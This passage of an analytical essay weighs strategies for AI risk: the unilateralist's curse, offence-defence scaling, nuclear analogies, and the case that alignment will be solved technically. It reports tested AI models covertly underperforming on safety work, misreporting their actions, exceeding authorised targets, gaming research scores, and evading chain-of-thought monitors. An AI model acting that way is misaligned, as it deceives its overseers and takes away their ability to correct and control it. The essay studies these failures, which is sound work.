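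Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, until the group as a whole is no longer biased towards action. They could share their evidence, hold a vote or defer to existing institutions. They could also correct their own estimates by asking what it would mean if everybody else had decided against acting. If the agents' prior beliefs about the value are centred on zero and have the same spread as their errors, each of two agents should act only when the estimated benefit exceeds 0.54, and each of four only when it exceeds 1. Microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety.

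*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* disputes the popular claim that the unilateralist's curse afflicts any group of agents, arguing that people who allow for their own fallibility largely escape it. Bostrom and colleagues accept this in theory but doubt that humans can do the necessary calculation.

Bostrom and colleagues also raise a more awkward objection to their own principle. History does not clearly show that conformity would have made things better, because dissenters began much of what people now regard as progress. They answer that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some rashness did them good. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on the objection.

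For AI, the answer depends mostly on the sign of *V*\*, the net value of publishing a model. If publishing does more good than harm, one bold publisher is enough to reach the right result, and quietists have no reason to want more caution. If it does more harm than good, the mistake is permanent, unlike many that dissenters have made.

The curse also applies when any one agent can block a plan that needs everyone. Suppose a treaty limiting AI would be worth +1 to the world on the same scale, and ten states must all join. The chance that at least one wrongly judges it harmful and stays out is 82 percent. So curtailment can fail because of either the most optimistic developer or the most sceptical government.

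### Offence and defence

The formula holds *p* constant as *n* grows. Many defenders of open-weight models consider this unrealistic, because the same release that helps attackers also helps the people who repair software and develop vaccines. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, presents one person who fears that it will take only one lunatic with a bioweapon, and another who replies that he will ask his own AI for a vaccine.

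If the number of holders grows from 4 to 200, each holder's *p* has to fall fiftyfold, from 0.1% to 0.002%, to keep the total risk unchanged. Defence has to keep pace with the number of holders, and any smaller improvement lets the total risk rise.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, informally define the offence-defence balance as the relative ease of carrying out and defending against attacks. Earlier scholars usually expressed it as a cost ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this ratio can change when both sides spend more. For example, a wall along half a border is nearly useless because attackers can go round it, while a wall along the whole border may be worth far more than twice as much.

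They apply the idea to undiscovered flaws in software. Suppose that a system has *N* flaws, that an attacker has the resources to find *A* of them and that defenders can find and repair *D*. The two sides search independently. The number of flaws that the attacker finds and the defenders miss is, on average,

min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*.

If a system has ten flaws and both sides put in equal effort, the attacker ends up with an average of 0.9 usable flaws when each side finds one, 2.5 when each finds five, 0.9 when each finds nine, and none when each finds all ten. More investment helps the attacker at first, because many of the flaws it finds are still unrepaired, and later helps the defenders, because they have found nearly all the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They add that defenders benefit if automated tools tend to find the same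 flaws, because defenders can repair any flaw that both sides find.

In the formula, *p* would rise at first as capable models spread and then fall. People who agree on this could still disagree about where the peak lies. The simple version also leaves out the new flaws that programmers add all the time, and it treats a flaw as closed once a defender has found it, even if users haven't installed the fix.

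The evidence on whether AI favours attackers or defenders is mixed. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes contests in which AI agents attacked and defended live systems and lost points if their services went down. When a defence counted only if it kept the service running, attackers and defenders succeeded at about the same rate, and the difference was not statistically significant. This weakens the claim that attackers inevitably win, but it does not prove that the two sides are equal. The contests also put both sides under the same constraints, whereas real hospitals and criminals face different ones. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which concerns organisations with poor security, reports Andrew Lohn's conclusion that AI will probably both increase the number and complexity of products to defend and help people design safer ones.

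Biology looks worse for defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage there and that AI may increase it. A software company can send a fix to every customer overnight, but a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges the argument that open models let more researchers find weaknesses but concludes that such models favour attackers.

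Tabarrok argues for calm on the grounds that the balance between offence and defence rarely changes, relying on a graph of deaths in conflict that shows no obvious long-run trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* accepts that the graph suggests some kind of stability, but objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance, because they also depend on how often anybody chooses to attack. Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argues that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. A shift towards offence could therefore raise *p* in two ways, by making attacks more likely to succeed and by encouraging more people to attack.

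### Waltz and Sagan on nuclear weapons

Political scientists had much the same argument about nuclear weapons. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) disputed the common opinion that more nuclear states mean more chances of nuclear war, which is the formula in words. He thought states become more cautious once they have nuclear weapons, because nuclear war is so destructive that even a small chance of retaliation makes governments careful. He expected new nuclear states to behave as carefully as the old ones. If so, *p* falls as *n* rises. He also counted the conventional wars that nuclear weapons prevent, which the formula ignores.

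Scott Sagan later debated him in a book of the same title, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. Sagan argued that armed forces, with their own routines and interests, control the weapons and often fail to do what a rational state would want. He did not claim that foreign leaders were mad. Stable deterrence requires that nobody attacks a rival who is about to get the bomb, that each side's weapons can survive a first strike, and that none goes off by accident or without authority. He compared the superpowers' experience to walking across thin ice, and did not think one safe crossing proved much about the next.

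Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate an unfair fight because Sagan has to be right only once, while Waltz has to be right every time. That description is reasonable if *p* stays roughly constant, but Waltz's main point was that it doesn't.

Waltz's argument fits AI badly. Deterrence needs an opponent who can be found and has something to lose, and an anonymous gang with a downloaded model may not meet either condition. Waltz also thought rapid spread might be destabilising, and wanted new nuclear states to have time to adjust. He counted seven nuclear states 35 years into the nuclear age and imagined perhaps eighteen eventually, while a published model can have thousands of holders within a week. Sagan's argument carries over better, at least to companies and ministries, which have routines and internal rivalries as armies do. But neither man had to consider a weapon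 that might act against its owner, because a warhead does not pursue goals of its own.

### Correlated failures and rising capability

The assumption that holders act independently of one another is convenient but often false. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) uses a closely related formula to estimate the chance of a secret weapons programme, and acknowledges that governments do not decide independently. Decisions by AI holders may be even less independent, because many holders run copies of the same model.

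Suppose that all 200 fail together or not at all, each still with *p* = 0.1%. The ten-year chance of a catastrophe drops from 86.5 percent to 1 percent, since there is in effect only one holder. But if it happens, 200 systems fail at once, which would be much harder to contain. Correlation is a more direct problem for the solutionist, because the figure of 11.2 percent assumes that the fix works. If there is a one-in-five chance that a hidden flaw makes the fix useless everywhere, the risk rises to 26 percent.

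Doubt about *p* also makes the holders' risks correlated. Someone evenly torn between the no-remedy and quietist settings should average the two results, which gives 43 percent, rather than the two values of *p*, which would give 63 percent.

The formula also treats the systems of year ten as no more dangerous than those of year one. If *p* is 0.1% for five years and 1% for the next five, even the 4 licensed holders face a risk of nearly 20%. An advocate of curtailment who expects this increase needs a cap on capability, not only on the number of holders. A solutionist who expects it needs safety methods that improve as fast as the systems do.

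### When the first system decides the outcome

Some people believe that the number of holders hardly matters, because the first superintelligent system will determine the outcome. Growiec and Prettner (2026) give a version of this argument in *The Economics of p(doom)*. Software can be copied perfectly onto all available hardware, and a system that improves itself can turn a small lead into a large one. Even if several such systems appear at about the same time, one may eventually dominate the others. People could not then regain control, so its makers would have to get its goals right on the first critical attempt.

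Call the chance that this goes wrong *q*. The total risk is then

1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)^(*nT*).

In an illustrative case with *q* = 30% and the quietist's tiny *p*, the risk is 30.0 percent with 4 holders and 30.1 percent with 200. If *p* is 0.1%, the risk is 33 percent with 4 holders and 90 percent with 200, so the number of holders still matters a great deal. The first-system view therefore makes *n* irrelevant only if the other holders are harmless, or if the first system arrives and stops them before they can do much.

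Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, takes the opposite view. He argues that an intelligence cut off from the world harms nobody, and that a connected one has to use weapons, laboratories or networks that people can already misuse. A new superintelligence therefore adds one to *n*. If 3,000 molecular biologists each have a one-in-a-million yearly chance of ending civilisation, its median lifetime is 231 years, and adding one more entity with the same chance shortens that by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, adding one shortens the median by less than seven hours.

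The result depends on the new holder being about as dangerous as a biologist. Sotos also considers a superintelligence with a 5 percent yearly chance of ending civilisation. Adding it to his 3,000 biologists would cut the median from 231 years to about 13. He replies that this is equivalent to giving 50,000 more people the means to destroy the world, and that this many people will have those means before a murderous machine exists. But even if those 50,000 people already had the means, adding the machine would halve the median, from about 14 years to 7.

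His argument that a superintelligence needs physical tools is stronger. Making seven billion doses of a new smallpox strain takes time, however clever the designer, and the people who control the laboratories could use that time to respond. Growiec and Prettner would answer that a system can acquire resources, and that people may hand over control themselves because their competitors do. In the second case, the number of holders matters again, because more rivals mean more pressure to let machines decide.

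If the first-system view is right, a ban that three developers evade may achieve nothing if one of them builds the first system. The solutionist's 95 percent adoption also matters little, because only the leading developer has to use the fix, and it has to work the first time.

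## The case that AI's dangers will be solved technically

The solutionist case has four premises:

1. Dangerous failures show up first in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe.
2. Fixes that researchers develop on those systems also work on stronger ones.
3. Safety research keeps pace with AI's growing abilities, because AI does more and more of the research.
4. Everyone who builds dangerous systems adopts the fixes.

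If all four premises are true, researchers can remove the dangers while development continues, much as engineers made flying safer by studying crashes. The engineers could do this only because each crash killed a limited number of people, so the argument needs the first premise.

The conclusion is less certain than any single premise. If each of the four premises had a 90 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about two in three. To be 90 percent sure of the conclusion, one would need to be more than 97 percent sure of each premise. This calculation understates the solutionist case a little, because a premise can be partly true. For example, fixes that usually carry over would still lower the risk.

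### AI agents that repair other models

Much of the best evidence for the first three premises comes from one experiment at Anthropic. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes how AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct faults in other AI models. The experiment covered ten alignment failures, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its restrictions). The test case for each failure was a small open model, with two to seven billion parameters, that clearly had the fault.

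Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the outcome. The agents knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw the test questions. They could not train the small model on answers from a stronger one, so any improvement had to come from the method.

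The score on each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed on each benchmark, so a model that rose from 0.4 to 0.7 had closed half the gap. They combined the results from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closes 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third therefore scores zero, although its ordinary average would be 60 percent.

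Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not known about. The gains persisted when the researchers applied the leading methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The repaired models also did better in almost every comparison using Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents adversarial conversations and a judge grades the replies.

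Anthropic states in its summary that the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities. But Chen and colleagues report in the appendix that the models became worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods passed the capability check because its samples were too small to rule out drops of less than about 11 to 13 points.

Another version of the paper has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which describes the result better. The agents did well at reducing faults that people had already identified and learned to measure.

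### Whether failures appear early

Solutionists have a reason to expect early warnings. A weak system that deceives people will usually do it badly, and one that exceeds its authority can do only limited damage, so developers should see clumsy versions of a failure before dangerous ones.

The Anthropic experiment cannot test this. Chen and colleagues admitted a model only if it scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on every safety benchmark, which ensured that the fault was visible and that there was room to improve. The experiment therefore shows what agents can do about a known fault, but not how many faults remain hidden until a system becomes powerful. Chen and colleagues raise this concern themselves, noting that some failures may be too new or too rare in weak models for anyone to have built a benchmark.

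After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the authorised target. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without OpenAI's production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. In line with the solutionist premise, the failure did real but limited harm, and the developer could then measure it and train against it.

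The other case is a fault that appeared only in the stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that Astra sometimes did less work on safety research than it could have, without telling the researchers. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes the test. Researchers made two versions of the same programming tasks, changing only names, comments and documentation so that one looked like safety research and the other like work on capabilities. Astra completed 10 percent of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and 16 percent in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol showed practically no difference.

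OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to hide its abilities or strategically obstruct safety work. The most likely explanation for the gap is excessive caution. When the researchers excluded every sample in which the model's written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt, the gap shrank from six points to 0.75 points. Asking the model to be careful made the gap 50% larger.

A solutionist can point out that OpenAI discovered GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance on safety research while the system was nowhere near ending civilisation. But the discovery was partly luck. On 20 August, employees noticed that some of their safety projects were making no progress, and one that had stalled for days sped up after the researcher switched to another model. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the company's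 misalignment monitors had not flagged the behaviour. A fault that did not slow anybody's work could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says its risk assessment is limited partly because a model's capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". If they do, the first clear failure could come from a system that is already dangerous.

### Whether fixes carry over

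A model 4.7 times larger than a two-billion-parameter one is still tiny compared with frontier models, so Chen and colleagues also tried a more realistic test. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early checkpoint, or saved intermediate version, of the somewhat stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The checkpoint had received some alignment training but not most of what Anthropic normally does. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set raised the checkpoint's score in a Petri audit to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8.

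That is an impressive result for about 2,400 training examples. Anthropic calls it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. But the researchers compared the result with the released model using the same audit score the agent was trying to raise, and picking the best of 50 attempts favours those that suit the audit. The two models were also close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. A developer facing superintelligence would need the method to work across a much wider gap, or across a long chain of small steps that each preserve what the previous one achieved.

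Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, is evidence that one such step can go well. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that it achieved the best scores of any model to date on the company's automated behavioural audit, and that it was much less likely than other recent models to take hard-to-reverse actions or exceed the limits it had been given. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that the audit covered roughly 2,000 scenarios and that the model improved on nearly every measure. Anthropic had broadened its alignment tests to cover longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents, though it acknowledges that the tests still have limits. The stronger model was also better behaved, as the second premise predicts.

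However, Anthropic did not treat the scores as proof of safety. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published with the model, keeps the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low", despite the best audit results so far. Anthropic had raised the rating from "very low" three weeks earlier, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, because incidents during hacking evaluations had made the company less certain.

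Fixes have also worked well but not completely. Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two earlier models not to act covertly and then ran 26 tests that differed from the training situations. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent in one model and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in the other, but a few serious cases remained. A rate of 0.4 percent may be acceptable for a chatbot, but an agent that carried out a thousand tasks like those in the tests would still act covertly about four times.

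A fix can also work in the tested situation but fail in a similar one. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises and checked whether it attacked third parties outside the scope of the task. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which had fewer runs. In OpenAI's own test, however, Astra never left the authorised target. The behaviour fell substantially when AISI stated the scope more explicitly, so the results may differ partly because one test set clearer limits. Chen and colleagues similarly found, on a small scale, that agents that improved a model on only one benchmark did not find methods that generalised.

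### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but decided against it in late September. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

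The regression is awkward for the second premise. GPT-6.1 was an update to a model that OpenAI had just described as its most aligned, yet it was worse in the respects the company had been working on. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* gives a likely part of the explanation. The new model had become better at finishing tasks that earlier models abandoned, and the persistence that helps an agent overcome obstacles can also lead it to exceed its limits. Jain described the balance as difficult. If training for ability works against training for restraint, a fix won't necessarily last as a model improves.

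Solutionists can reply that the system worked, because the tests found the problem before customers did and the company cancelled a planned launch. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. OpenAI's own account, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is mixed. The model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated, which makes good test scores less informative. OpenAI therefore repaired much of the regression, but the more capable model it shipped was, by its own tests, no better aligned than the one released in September.

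### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers use other AI models to check this text for signs of deception or sabotage. Monitorability is the degree to which such checks reveal what the model is doing. It matters to solutionists because behavioural tests cover only the situations that testers thought to create, while written reasoning can reveal a bad motive before the model acts on it.

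OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol but harder to monitor. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When researchers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could underperform in evaluations and sometimes complete sabotage tasks without being detected. OpenAI emphasises that these findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate restrictions overall.

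The two findings are hard to separate. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If a monitor caught 80 percent of Sol's misbehaviour and 40 percent of Astra's, for example, Astra would receive half as many flags even if both models misbehaved equally often. The test built after the Hugging Face break-in measures what a model does rather than what it writes, so at least some of Astra's improvement is probably real. But it becomes harder to know how much as monitorability declines.

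In *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warns that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment" and says the fear that models could come to disable or evade their monitors is very valid. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is even better than earlier models at evading chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI wants to develop auditing methods that do not depend on the chain of thought.

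### Whether safety research can keep pace

Experienced researchers are scarce and expensive, so solutionists hope that AI can multiply them. In an earlier Anthropic project, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that AI agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem, how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. For their later experiment, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had published on one of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours to devise a method. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

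The cost was low too. Chen and colleagues estimated that each agent cost about $4 an hour, and they paid the humans $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the hardware for training, while one person working for eight hours would cost $1,200.

The comparison favors the agents in several ways, most of which Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, whereas each team of agents tried roughly 150 methods and kept the best, so its score may partly reflect luck. A human idea that failed the capability check scored zero, and on three of the seven failures no human idea both passed the check and scored above zero. Anthropic's most striking figure, that agents closed 85 percent of the deception gap and humans closed 20 percent, uses the average human idea. The agents' advantage over the best human proposal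 for deception was only 20 percent.

Chen and colleagues take the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search widely for methods and people refine what the agents find. This seems right, because the agents mostly improved on known techniques. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods were variants of one published approach, and in a single trial, removing the initial literature review lowered performance by nearly nine points. Starting an agent from a human idea gave no measurable benefit, perhaps because all the agents had already read the human literature.

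Agents can also cheat. An AI monitor found 39 suspected or confirmed attempts among the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 percent, and none became a reported result. In two-thirds of these cases, the agent had only re-run the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most cases because Opus 4.8's misbehaviour still tends to appear in its written reasoning. It adds that this may not hold for future models, so the third premise also depends on whether their reasoning can be monitored.

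Researchers may also fail to notice honest mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the plan can fail even if AI agents don't sabotage the work. Much of alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks with no clear test of success, such as judging whether an argument for a system's safety is sound. If AI agents make systematic errors on these tasks and neither human nor AI reviewers notice, developers will be confident in a system that is not aligned. Benchmarks guard against this only where they exist, and Chen and colleagues chose their ten failures partly because benchmarks existed for them.

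The speed of safety research matters less than its speed relative to capabilities research. Suppose that, at today's pace, a catastrophic system is five years away and a reliable method of aligning it is six. If AI doubles the speed of both, the system arrives after two and a half years and the method after three, so the method is still late. To arrive in time, alignment would have to speed up at least 1.2 times as much as capabilities. Chen and colleagues worry that AI will instead speed up capabilities more, because gains in capability are easier to detect than gains in safety, and because serious failures may appear only in agentic tasks that run for days.

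There is little evidence on how much AI speeds up safety research relative to capabilities research. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of development that it could attribute to AI, and judged Opus 5.5 to be far from replacing its researchers. OpenAI classified GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model it had released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. If Astra's weaker performance on safety tasks were typical, AI would speed up capabilities research more than safety research. OpenAI traced this gap in performance to training, finding that it was close to zero early in reinforcement learning and grew to six points. The gap disappeared when OpenAI undid the effect of one set of training data, but the procedure was experimental and did not establish the cause.

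### Whether everyone will adopt the fixes

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has claimed that customers will demand aligned agents, so companies will have a commercial reason to provide them. He has a point, since any business would complain about the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, which exceeded its instructions and then misreported what it did. The Anthropic experiment also suggests that some fixes may be cheap, although customers may object to losing ten points of instruction-following.

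But customers pay for models aligned with them. They may like a model that flatters them, and they have little reason to pay for protection against harm to strangers. Someone planning a fraud wants a system that stays under control, reports accurately and does as he asks, just as a bank does. He wants to remove only the refusals. So the premise is more plausible for loss of control, which also threatens the customer, than for misuse.

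Opus 5.5's test results differed between the two parts. It had the best behavioural audit to date, but without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in production, it refused malicious requests in agentic settings at the lowest rate of the models the company compared. Anthropic can add filters on its own servers, but the holder of an open-weight model can leave them out and train the refusals away. Market demand does not stop these holders, and in the illustrative model of 200 holders, the ten who refused a fix caused most of the remaining risk.

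Solutionists can answer that only a few companies build the strongest systems, and that these companies have customers, reputations and safety teams. That is reasonable for the months before anyone else has comparable models. Once open-weight models catch up, solutionists need an argument about defence, because not everyone with the same capability will be using an aligned model.

### Nielsen's objection

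Michael Nielsen, a physicist known for his work on quantum computing, thinks the focus on alignment misses the main danger, which comes from the power a superintelligent system confers, whether or not the system obeys. A deep understanding of nature can be used for both good and harm. Physicists who wanted to understand the atom also made the bomb possible, and a perfectly aligned system that makes science much easier may uncover cheap ways to cause mass death.

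He has also argued that practical alignment work accelerates AI development, because it makes AI products more attractive to customers, investors and governments. Zuckerberg's claim, if correct, supports this. The more customers insist on aligned agents, the more alignment research contributes to sales, and the sooner powerful systems spread.

A solutionist might reply that an aligned system would refuse to reveal such discoveries. This works only if the system puts society's interests above the user's when they conflict, and only while its developer controls it. The developer, and anyone who steals from it, would still have access to the discoveries.

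The better reply is that defenders get the same tools and can use them to repair software and design vaccines. If leading developers give their systems to defenders first, the defenders have a head start of about the time open-weight models take to catch up, which is four to seven months for hacking skills. OpenAI takes roughly this approach with Astra, but Bensinger reports the company's warning that a model which helps firms find weaknesses makes "those weaknesses easier to exploit", and that its security checks may slow or stop legitimate defensive work.

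The reply is stronger for software than for biology, where defenders need far longer to act on what they learn. Nielsen's objection therefore doesn't refute solutionism, but it means solutionists need technical progress in vaccines, secure software and screening of dangerous materials, as well as AI systems that do what their makers intend.

### When safety work could raise the risk

Whether safety work raises the risk by averting a disaster that would have led to a ban, as Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest it might, depends on a few quantities. Let *f* be the chance of eventual destruction without a given safety technique if development continues, and *g* the chance with it. Let *b* be the chance that a disaster which the technique would have prevented leads to a lasting ban. If that disaster is otherwise certain to happen, the technique raises the risk when

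*g* > (1 − *b*)*f*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a technique lowers the chance of destruction from 50 to 40 percent. If a disaster would lead to a ban 30 percent of the time, the risk without the technique is 35 percent, so the technique does harm. If a disaster would lead to a ban only 10 percent of the time, the risk without it is 45 percent, so the technique helps. The risks with and without the technique are equal when a disaster would lead to a ban 20 percent of the time. The argument is weak against a technique that works at every level of capability. If such a technique lowered the chance of destruction from 50 to 5 percent, it would be worth having unless a disaster would lead to a ban more than 90 percent of the time.

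The argument therefore holds only if a technique stops small failures but does little about large ones, which amounts to denying the second premise. It also requires that a visible, limited disaster would otherwise come first. If the first serious failure would be fatal, there is no earlier warning to lose. Finally, governments would have to respond with a lasting ban. The incidents of 2026 do not settle whether governments would do so, since they were much smaller than the destruction of a city. OpenAI paused after its own, then resumed training.

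Safety research can also provide warnings without a disaster. The public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra's deceptive behaviour and GPT-6 Astra's reduced monitorability because researchers looked for them. The argument applies most to techniques that suppress failures and much less to tests that reveal them, although a test that made a dangerous system look safe would have the same effect as suppressing an accident.

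### What solutionists need to believe about spread

Solutionists can accept that capabilities reach new holders within months, provided that fixes and defences arrive sooner. The Anthropic experiment suggests that finding a fix for a known fault may take days, but checking it on a frontier model and getting thousands of organisations to install defences takes much longer. A lag of four to seven months is long enough to find a fix, but often too short to check it and get defences installed.

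Solutionists do not need a way to stop AI from spreading in general, but they need either safeguards that still work after a model is published or enough control over the most dangerous capabilities to keep them on company servers until defences are ready. A solutionist who favours the second option is asking for restrictions on publication, which is a mild form of curtailment, though it does not limit development.

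The harm from each new holder of a model must be small even when the holder rejects every safety measure. Alignment research cannot ensure this, because those holders will not use it. Whether the harm is small depends on how much the models help people who want to cause it and how many such people there are.

The answer solutionists need most is that defenders must keep up. If alignment succeeds at the leading companies but defence falls behind, the remaining danger comes from misuse of AI systems held by parties those companies do not control. The companies' aligned systems reduce that danger only to the extent that defenders use them.

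## The case that fears about advanced AI are overblown

Solutionists need defenders to keep up with attackers. Quietists want that too, but they think the rest of the danger is much smaller than solutionists believe. They have four arguments:

1. AI's abilities will stop growing, or will grow slowly.
2. Ability is not power, because institutions and physical limits stand between a capable system and any large effect on the world.
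3. People will have time to correct errors as they appear.
4. Talk of extinction serves the commercial or political ends of those who spread it.

The solutionist case is seriously weakened if any of its premises is false, whereas a quietist may need only one of the first three arguments to succeed. If each argument had a 50 percent chance of being right, and they were independent, at least one would be right 87.5 percent of the time. That figure overstates the strength of the quietist case, because AI that rapidly improved itself could defeat all three arguments together, and each covers only some of the dangers. Slow adoption by companies doesn't hinder a terrorist, for example. The claim about motives doesn't show how large the danger is, since people can profit from a true warning.

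### The normal technology thesis

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the most developed version of quietism in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can have large effects. They argue that people can keep control of AI, as they did with earlier inventions, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They call this the median outcome, decline to attach probabilities to it, and leave military AI out of their analysis.

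Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages of technological change. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the spread of its use through society. Each stage has its own speed limits. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics, because factories gained little until their owners rebuilt them around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades as well.

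Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told new supporters that they may not have understood the thesis, and that one product update should not change anybody's view of where AI is going. The thesis allows for fast progress in methods. In the conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds unless some future discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself, makes later effects very different from earlier ones.

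### Whether AI's abilities will stall

A quietist who expects a stall needs to believe that

- progress depends on computation, data and ideas that developers cannot keep increasing at the present rate
- AI will not make up the shortage by doing the research itself
- systems at the level where progress stops will be too weak to cause a catastrophe.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad criticises the idea that a self-improving AI system would get better at improving itself and so quickly become vastly more intelligent than people. He thinks supporters of this idea have not justified the growth they assume, because good ideas get harder to find, a single slow step can hold up all the others, and large increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in performance. He cites economists who found that doubling the density of computer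 chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

Rising difficulty is not enough to prevent an explosion, however. Suppose that each doubling of AI's ability needs *k* times as much research as the one before, and also makes AI do research twice as fast. Each doubling then takes *k*/2 times as long as the last, so progress speeds up if *k* is below 2. If the first doubling takes a year and *k* is 1.5, the next two take nine months and just under seven. If *k* is 2.5, they take 15 months and almost 19. Chip density doubled roughly twenty times while research effort rose eighteenfold. By that measure *k* is only about 1.16, and progress would speed up.

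Thorstad's case therefore rests mainly on bottlenecks. If experiments have to wait for computing time, a doubling of ability might make research only 10 percent faster, and with *k* at 1.16 each doubling would take about 5 percent longer than the last. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues, from inside the field, that progress will probably be rapid for a year or more but that models are unlikely to keep accelerating it on their own after that.

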